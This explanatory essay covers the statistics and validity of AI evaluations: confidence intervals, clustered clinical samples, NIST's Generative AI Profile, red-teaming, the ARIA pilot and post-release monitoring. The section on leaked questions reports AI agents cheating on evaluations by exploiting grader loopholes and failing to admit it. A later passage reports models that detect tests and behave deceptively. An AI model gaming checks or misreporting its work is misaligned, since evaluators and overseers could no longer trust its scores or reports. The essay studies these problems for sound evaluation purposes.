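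Suppose an evaluator asks *n* questions *K* times each, and the model's chance of answering question *i* correctly is *p*ᵢ. If the trials are independent, the variance of the average score as an estimate of benchmark accuracy is the average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), divided by *nK*. For generalized accuracy, the evaluator adds the variance of *p*ᵢ across questions, divided by *n*. Repeating the questions shrinks the first term, which comes from the model's inconsistency. The second term comes from which questions the benchmark's designers happened to pick, so it shrinks only if the evaluator adds more questions.

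Two imaginary models show the difference. Model A always answers the same 83 questions correctly and fails the other 17. Model B has an 83% chance of answering each question correctly. The table gives the standard error of each model's score in percentage points.

| | Benchmark accuracy, 1 run | Benchmark accuracy, 10 runs | Generalized accuracy, 1 run | Generalized accuracy, 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
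| Model A | 0 | 0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Model B | 3.8 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 1.2 |

Running Model A ten times teaches the evaluator nothing about how it would do on new questions.

Real models fall between these extremes. NIST analysed results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading simple tables and one about judging whether arguments are logically valid. They answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. On the table task, the models were therefore closer to Model A, and an evaluator would gain more from adding questions than from repeating them.

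NIST also found that, on GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A company could truthfully say that its model beat a rival on the benchmark without having shown that it is better at science questions of that kind. The usual formula for the standard error, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, gives valid confidence intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

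NIST also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, a type of regression that can estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. These regressions often give narrower intervals and can help evaluators find faulty questions, but they require more assumptions, only some of which the evaluator can check.

Even the simpler methods assume that the questions resemble a random sample from a larger population of questions. Benchmark designers rarely have a complete list of possible questions to draw from, so that population is partly hypothetical. A hospital is in a better position because it can draw at random from its own records.

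### Counting independent cases

A clinic is testing a tool that summarises appointments. It will accept serious errors in up to 6% of summaries, and its reviewers find them in 12 of 400, or 3%. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. The Wilson interval, which works well for low rates, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

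where *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of cases and *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.03 and *n* = 400, the interval runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%. All of it is below 6%, so the tool passes.

But the 400 summaries come from only 40 patients, ten each. If the tool makes a mistake with one patient's list of drugs, it may repeat it at every appointment, so ten summaries of that patient carry less information than summaries of ten different people. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if results for the same patient are no more alike than results for different patients, and 1 if they are always identical. Suppose it is 0.2. The design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance, is 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8. Dividing 400 by 2.8 gives an effective sample of about 143, and the interval becomes 1.2% to 7.3%. The clinic cannot tell from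 this result whether the tool passes or fails.

Collecting more summaries from the same patients would not help. With a correlation of 0.2, 40 patients cannot yield an effective sample larger than 40/0.2 = 200. The table assumes that the observed rate stays at 3%.

| Test | Effective sample | 95% interval | Pass shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 patients, one summary each | 400 | 1.7%–5.2% | Yes |
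| 200 patients, two each | 333 | 1.6%–5.4% | Yes |
| 40 patients, ten each | 143 | 1.2%–7.3% | No |
| 40 patients, unlimited summaries | 200 | 1.4%–6.4% | No |

Because the clinic does not know the correlation and can't estimate it well from 12 errors, it should try several values. The result is no longer a pass if the correlation is above about 0.07, so to rely on the pass, the clinic would need good evidence that errors hardly cluster.

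Even a tool that gets through 300 independent trials without a failure could have a true failure rate of about 1%. A tool with that rate would get a perfect score about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

None of these intervals accounts for mistakes by the reviewers. If the reviewers miss a quarter of serious errors, the 12 they found imply a total of 16, or 4%, before any allowance for chance. The intervals also don't cover changes in the wording of prompts or in working conditions, which the 800-2 draft warns may add random or systematic variation. In November 2025, NIST itself listed capturing measurement uncertainty, and carrying it through to the final result, among the unfinished parts of its ARIA pilot, which combines several types of data about an AI system.

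The draft's reporting practices cover sharing evaluation details and qualifying claims. The draft suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual items as well as averages, and it treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The clinic could report that reviewers found serious errors in 12 of 400 summaries from 40 of its patients (3%; 95% interval 1.2% to 7.3%, assuming a correlation of 0.2), and that this does not establish that the error rate is below 6%.

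### Leaked questions and exploited scoring

A test score can be misleading even when its confidence interval is narrow. Suppose a model can answer 70% of a certain kind of question, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of a 1,000-question benchmark because they were in its training data. It will score about 76%, with an interval of roughly 73% to 79%, which excludes the true 70%. A larger benchmark with the same share of memorised answers would give a narrower interval around the same wrong score.

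NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) uses sequestered test data in response to this problem. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), organisations can volunteer models for testing, and others can provide data to test leading models on. NIST will test all models with the same data and metrics and publish the results. The first three tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST plans to add language processing later, so a hospital cannot yet use AITE to test a text summariser.

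Sequestering the data prevents outsiders from inspecting the questions, so participants depend on NIST and the data providers to find wrong answers in the answer key. Princeton University researchers found such errors in a public customer-service benchmark. When they kept only verified tasks, almost every model scored better at predicting its own failures.

Secret data also does not stop a model from exploiting the test itself. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, describe how CAISI searched its own logs for cases of this by models with access to tools. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it. A model may find information that gives away the solution, or satisfy the automatic marker without doing the task properly. Successful cheating appeared in 0.1% to 4.8% of the logs, depending on the benchmark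 and the type of cheating, and CAISI treats these figures as lower bounds.

The definition does not depend on whether the model broke an explicit rule or understood what the evaluator wanted. NIST's *Background* to the research explains that validity depends on the evaluator's intent, and that loopholes penalise models that stick to the intended task. It also describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made common benchmarks impossible to solve honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. According to CyberScoop, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating attempted it, and that the models did not reliably admit this when asked.

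Hamin and Edelman recommend setting clear rules, reducing loopholes and reviewing the transcripts, with AI tools to help search them. An evaluator who reads only the final scores would count a task passed by cheating as a success, and the confidence interval would not reflect the error.

### Measuring qualities such as fairness

A clean test that nobody has exploited may still measure the wrong thing, and so lack construct validity. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, CAISI's list of open research questions, Keller, Steed and Bergman give the example of claims about "mathematical reasoning" that rest on accuracy on maths problems. The problem is acute for fairness because people disagree about what fairness means.

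Suppose the hospital's tool omits a critical fact from 4% of summaries for patients with an interpreter and 2% of summaries for other patients, and never more than one fact per summary. If records contain eight critical facts on average for patients with an interpreter and four for the others, the tool omits 0.5% of critical facts in both groups. A vendor could call this equal treatment, but patients with interpreters could reply that they are twice as likely to get a dangerous summary. More data would make both figures more precise but would not settle which one measures fairness.

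At a June 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Abigail Jacobs of the University of Michigan warned that badly chosen evaluations can hide unequal effects on particular groups. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research argued that some risks of whole systems are hard to measure concretely without measurement modelling, a set of techniques from the social sciences. Psychologists, for example, cannot observe depression directly, so they define it, choose observable symptoms, and test whether the resulting score behaves as they would expect from the definition. Wallach also said that nobody can interpret a measurement without considering the assumptions behind it.

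She distinguished several types of validity. Content validity is about whether a measurement covers the parts of the concept, so a fairness score based only on omissions would miss misleading emphasis. Convergent validity is about whether different methods agree. If the omission rates are equal but doctors and patients both report worse summaries for one group, the hospital should suspect its metric. Consequential validity is about what happens when people use the score. For example, a hospital might cut its checks on interpreted appointments because the two groups have equal omission rates per fact.

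NIST accepted much of this argument in 2023. In subcategory 2.3 of the Map function, it tells organisations to identify and document testing considerations, including "construct validation". This fits the Playbook's advice to recheck measurements in new contexts. Keller and colleagues go further, writing that many current evaluations do not precisely state what they measured, let alone whether the measurements are valid. They also want to know how best to involve users, subject experts and the public.

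Keller and colleagues list how to develop construct validity as an open question, whereas Wallach pointed to existing techniques. She is right that evaluators need not start from nothing, and the hospital could check its omission metric against doctors' reports now. But tests developed for people do not automatically work on AI. In NIST's analysis of GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. A test that separates a novice from an expert may therefore not separate a weaker model from a stronger one, so evaluators have to establish its validity again for AI.

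Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon told the workshop that frontline workers and community members rarely have real power over how measurements are designed, even in projects that include them. Under Map 2.3, the hospital could choose the rate per fact and document its reasons without consulting any patient who uses an interpreter.

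## Testing generative AI before release and in use

A hospital that uses an AI tool only to write summaries can list the facts a good summary must contain and count the omissions. The general model behind the tool may also write computer code, answer legal questions and invent bedtime stories, and nobody can list every correct answer to such requests. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), known by its subtitle as the Generative AI Profile, is the agency's guide to such models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to produce it. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the profile remains available.

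A profile applies the AI RMF to a particular setting or technology. NIST attaches each suggested action to one of the framework's subcategories and gives it a code. MS-2.5-001, for example, is the first action under Measure 2.5, the subcategory on validity and reliability. NIST also tags each action with one or more of twelve risks, which it says organisations could group roughly as follows.

| Possible group | Risks |
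|---|---|
| Malfunction | Confabulation (confident false content); dangerous, violent or hateful content; harmful bias or homogenisation; value chain and component integration (parts from suppliers that nobody can trace or vet) |
| Misuse | Information on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; human-AI configuration (such as over-reliance); information integrity; information security; obscene, degrading or abusive content |
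| Effects on society | Environmental impacts; intellectual property |
| All three | Data privacy |

The actions cover these risks unevenly. NIST drew them from a public working group that concentrated on governance, testing before release, incident disclosure and content provenance (where a piece of content came from). As a result, several actions under Measure 1.1 concern provenance, although that subcategory is about choosing metrics. Only 16 of the 22 Measure subcategories have any actions, and Measure 2.4, on monitoring a system in production, has none. Some actions under Manage cover monitoring. NIST also tells organisations to keep using the original framework and Playbook.

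### What tests before release miss

NIST writes that some risks of generative AI are unknown, which makes them hard to define or evaluate, and that others are hard to estimate because the users, uses, inputs and outputs vary widely. It says estimation is even harder because outsiders can see little of the training data and because of the "generally immature state of the science of AI measurement and safety today".

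According to Appendix A of the profile, existing tests may be inadequate, unsystematic or badly matched to the conditions of use. One of NIST's examples is the professional licensing exam. A person who passes a medical exam has usually also spent years with patients, so the score is a reasonable sign of abilities the exam doesn't test, but a model's score is not. NIST also warns that jailbreaking tests, in which people write prompts to get around a model's restrictions, may not systematically assess validity or reliability.

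MS-2.5-001 advises against extrapolating a system's performance from "narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments". Suppose a vendor shows a hospital five excellent summaries. Even if the vendor picked the records at random, a tool that fails 45% of the time would produce five excellent summaries in a row about 5% of the time.

Even a larger laboratory test can miss what happens in use. NIST expects prompt sensitivity and the variety of real settings to widen the gap between test results and real performance. A model may list all of a patient's allergies when a tester asks for "a full summary" but omit one when a tired doctor types "quick version pls". In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of the whole field, writing that static benchmarks have validity problems and case-by-case testing rarely scales.

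Long-term and society-wide effects are even harder to measure. NIST mentions "algorithmic monocultures", in which many organisations rely on the same model and so fail together. A new drug name that confuses one tool would cause trouble in one hospital if ten hospitals each used a different tool, but in all ten at once if they used the same one. Each hospital could test its own copy carefully without measuring this risk.

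In MS-1.1-009, NIST asks organisations to record the risks they cannot quantify and explain why they cannot. The action adds some detail to the framework's own instruction by giving examples of reasons, including technological limitations and resource constraints. Its text covers "all GAI risks", but NIST tagged it only with information integrity, so a risk manager who filters the profile for confabulation or privacy would not see it.

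### Participation, field testing and red-teaming

NIST suggests that organisations supplement current tests with structured public feedback until better tests exist. The methods provide different information, and a hospital could use them in sequence.

Participatory methods, such as focus groups, small user studies and surveys, are good for finding out which problems matter to people. Patients who speak through an interpreter might tell the hospital that doctors now read the summary and ask them fewer questions, a problem missing from the hospital's list of five risks. They could also say which of the two fairness measures, omissions per fact or omissions per summary, matters more to them. But a focus group of a dozen people cannot show how often a problem occurs, and people cannot report omissions they don't know about.

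Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws. Red-teamers could feed the summary tool records that mention a relative's diabetes and see whether it assigns the disease to the patient. A single success proves that the failure is possible. But if 40 of 1,000 attacks work, that does not mean 4% of ordinary summaries will go wrong, because attackers choose unusual inputs and repeat whatever works. A run of failed attacks proves little unless the attackers were skilled. NIST notes that results depend on the team's background and expertise, and suggests using specialists, members of the public, AI systems or some combination.

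Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, and an undisclosed US government partner recruited red-teamers for an October 2024 exercise from the 30 highest scorers in an earlier NIST exercise, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025). The teams attacked office software from four model owners and assessed how useful the Generative AI Profile was as a framework for doing so. Picking the best attackers is sensible for finding weaknesses, but it makes the results even less representative of ordinary users.

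Field testing comes closest to measuring how likely a harm is. Evaluators study how people use and interpret a system's output and what they do next, sometimes in a randomised experiment. This could help the hospital measure the risk that doctors will stop checking the full record, which it has not yet measured. Suppose a six-month field test with planted errors finds that the share of omissions doctors catch falls from 90% to 75%. At 200 omissions a year, the number of patients exposed would rise from 20 to 50 without any change in the model.

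Training data is also less likely to contaminate a field test, according to *Reality Check* (2025), because developers cannot easily anticipate the varied prompts of thousands of testers. A test with ten doctors following a script would lose most of that advantage. Field tests are poor at catching rare failures. A failure that occurs once in every 10,000 summaries has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000. Doctors in a study, like recruiters in a trial, may also check more carefully than usual.

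### The ARIA pilot

NIST has itself tried to combine several kinds of test in a program called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). NIST's earlier evaluations focused on accuracy, bias or separate technical capabilities, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot.

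According to the instructions NIST (2025) published, each of the pilot's three scenarios represented a type of risk. An application that discusses television series without spoilers represented systems that must protect private or dangerous information. A meal planner that must respect dietary needs represented the risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias. A travel planner represented systems that confidently state falsehoods. These substitutes let people attack the applications without handling anything dangerous. Their weakness is that a model may withhold spoilers much less reliably, or more reliably, than it withholds instructions for making a poison.

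Each scenario had three levels of testing. In model testing, NIST used scripted prompts, such as a request for hamburgers and hot dogs suitable for someone with coeliac disease. Red-teamers tried to make the application break its rules. Field testers pursued their own interests, such as planning a trip they might take, then filled in a questionnaire. An application broke the rules if it released forbidden information or withheld permitted information, so it could not get a perfect score by refusing everything.

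Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations of 508 conversations. When asked whether an application had broken its rules, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times. They could not tell 111 times, or in 15% of the answers, even though they could read the conversations and the subjects were as mundane as meals and television. These counts do not show how often an ordinary user would encounter a violation, because some testers were trying to cause one.

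NIST combined the annotations and questionnaires into the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which runs from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. The pilot used it to score validity and reliability, and NIST published three examples.

| | Application A, travel | Application B, television | Application C, meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
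| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

In each example, the overall score equals the worst of the three scores above it. This is cautious, but it can let a small amount of evidence determine the result. Application C's 6.30 comes entirely from model testing, for which NIST lists only eight meal prompts. Averaging the three levels would have given about 4.2.

The scores beneath the totals are more informative. Application B's field testers gave it a risk score of 0 for revealing spoilers but a middling 5 for helpfulness and completeness, so it may have avoided spoilers by saying too little. For applications A and C, the annotators' field-test scores indicated more risk than the users' did, possibly because a person planning a trip doesn't know which details are wrong, although the two groups also answered different questions.

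CoRIx is an example of what Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, call a measurement tree. The data are the leaves, and each branch summarises what lies below it using a rule that the evaluator chooses. For example, if the results 1, 3, 2 and 2 are grouped into two pairs, the tree's top score is 2 when every branch takes the average and 3 when every branch takes the maximum. Publishing the whole tree lets readers see the evaluator's choice of rules and disagree with it.

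One tree ranks at or below another only if both have the same structure and rules and each value in the first is at or below the matching value in the second. If one meal planner does better in red-teaming and another in field testing, neither ranks above the other, which is inconvenient for a buyer choosing between them. Greenberg and colleagues add that until there are better methods for expressing uncertainty, the trees are better suited to describing models than to comparing them directly. NIST likewise says that comparisons across its three examples are not meaningful, because each is a different application and task.

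NIST also waited until testing was over to decide which questions counted towards validity. It plans to make that decision part of the design of future evaluations and to consider giving some questions more weight. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations, so other organisations can now try the approach. The pilot shows that the three kinds of evidence can go into one structure, but showing that the resulting score predicts harm in real use would require following the applications after release.

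### Monitoring after release

In 2025 CAISI asked practitioners what prevents them from monitoring deployed AI systems. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) draw on three workshops and 87 papers to sort monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is dependable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with rules, and what large-scale effects it has.

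Practitioners lack trusted standards for any of this, and one participant said it is often unclear "what exactly to monitor and how". Even the simplest check, whether the system still works, requires correct answers to compare its output with, and in live use these are often late, expensive or unavailable. The hospital's software saves every summary automatically, but a person has to read the patient's full record to discover that a summary left out an allergy.

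Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected them. User feedback is an unreliable substitute for research. Participants warned that most people ignore pop-up surveys and that those who respond tend to be unhappy. Some employees also use AI through personal accounts, which their employers cannot monitor.

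Other gaps arise because a developer may not know how customers use its model, and customers cannot see inside it. Sharing logs would help both, but the logs may contain personal data, and companies have little incentive to report incidents. A model also becomes, in one participant's words, "impossible to retract" once its developer releases the weights for anyone to download.

Harms spread thinly over many people are especially easy to miss. If a summary tool raised the rate of misdiagnosis from 1.0% to 1.1% in a hospital with 20,000 patients a year, the hospital would have 220 misdiagnoses instead of 200. No single incident report would reveal the increase, because any one of the patients might have been misdiagnosed anyway. The hospital's yearly totals would not reveal it either, because the standard error of the difference between a year with the tool and a year without it is also about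 20. If 100 similar hospitals pooled their records, the excess would be 2,000 cases against a standard error of about 200, which is too large to put down to chance.

Some of the obstacles also affect the methods NIST recommends. One participant said an organisation can take months to approve a field study, even one exempt from human-subjects rules. By then the vendor may have replaced the model.

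The evidence is limited because CAISI worked from notes of the workshops, two of which were invitation-only, and the literature review stopped at June 2025. The number of comments about a problem reflects how much attention it gets, not how serious it is. Rao and colleagues set out to document the gaps rather than fill them, so their report does not include a tested monitoring procedure.

### Speculative risks and findings that age

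The Generative AI Profile leaves out "speculative risks" that might arise in more advanced systems because NIST limited the document to risks with existing empirical evidence. NIST says future updates may add others. This is a reasonable rule for a guide to measurement. An organisation can't do much with a metric for a system that doesn't exist, and a long list of hypothetical dangers could draw money away from addressing harms that are already happening.

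But NIST did not apply the rule very strictly. Its section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons begins with what generative AI may enable "in the future", and the studies it cites there found little added danger. NIST presumably included the subject because the harm could be severe, and the same argument could apply to some of the risks it left out.

Some risks that were once speculative have also now been observed. None of the twelve risks covers a model that behaves differently because it detects a test. By March 2026, Rao and colleagues could cite cases of models detecting evaluations, and they listed deceptive behaviour as a barrier to monitoring. NIST would have done better to follow its own advice in MS-1.1-009 by naming the speculative risks, explaining why nobody could measure them yet, and saying what evidence would bring them into the main list. It could have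 done this without inventing probabilities.

Evidence about a risk that NIST did include can also go out of date. In the profile, NIST cites research from OpenAI and RAND and concludes that language models gave minimal help with planning a biological weapons attack beyond what a search engine provides. NIST limited this conclusion to the leading models at the time of the studies.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. In September 2026, in *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, Anthropic treated Opus 5.5, a later model, as having reached the company's threshold for helping with non-novel chemical or biological weapons.

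These findings neither contradict one another nor form a trend. The 2024 conclusion concerns information and planning. Hong and colleagues measured physical work, where a novice with perfect instructions can still contaminate a sample. Anthropic's threshold is a company's rule for deciding how to handle a model, and a company may sensibly act as though a model has crossed it before anyone has measured the model's effect on real people. Each later model also had capabilities that the earlier studies could not test.

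A result of "no significant difference" also does not rule out a real effect. Suppose a trial splits 153 people evenly and 10% of those without AI finish the tasks. AI would have to raise that figure to about 27% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A smaller increase could matter a great deal if the task were making a weapon.

To find out whether the danger has grown, researchers would have to repeat the trial with newer models, similar novices and the same tasks. Until they do, anyone citing one of these results should give the model, the participants, the task and the date. A developer that relied on the 2024 passage to call a 2026 model safe would be extrapolating from a narrow assessment of different systems, which MS-2.5-001 warns against.
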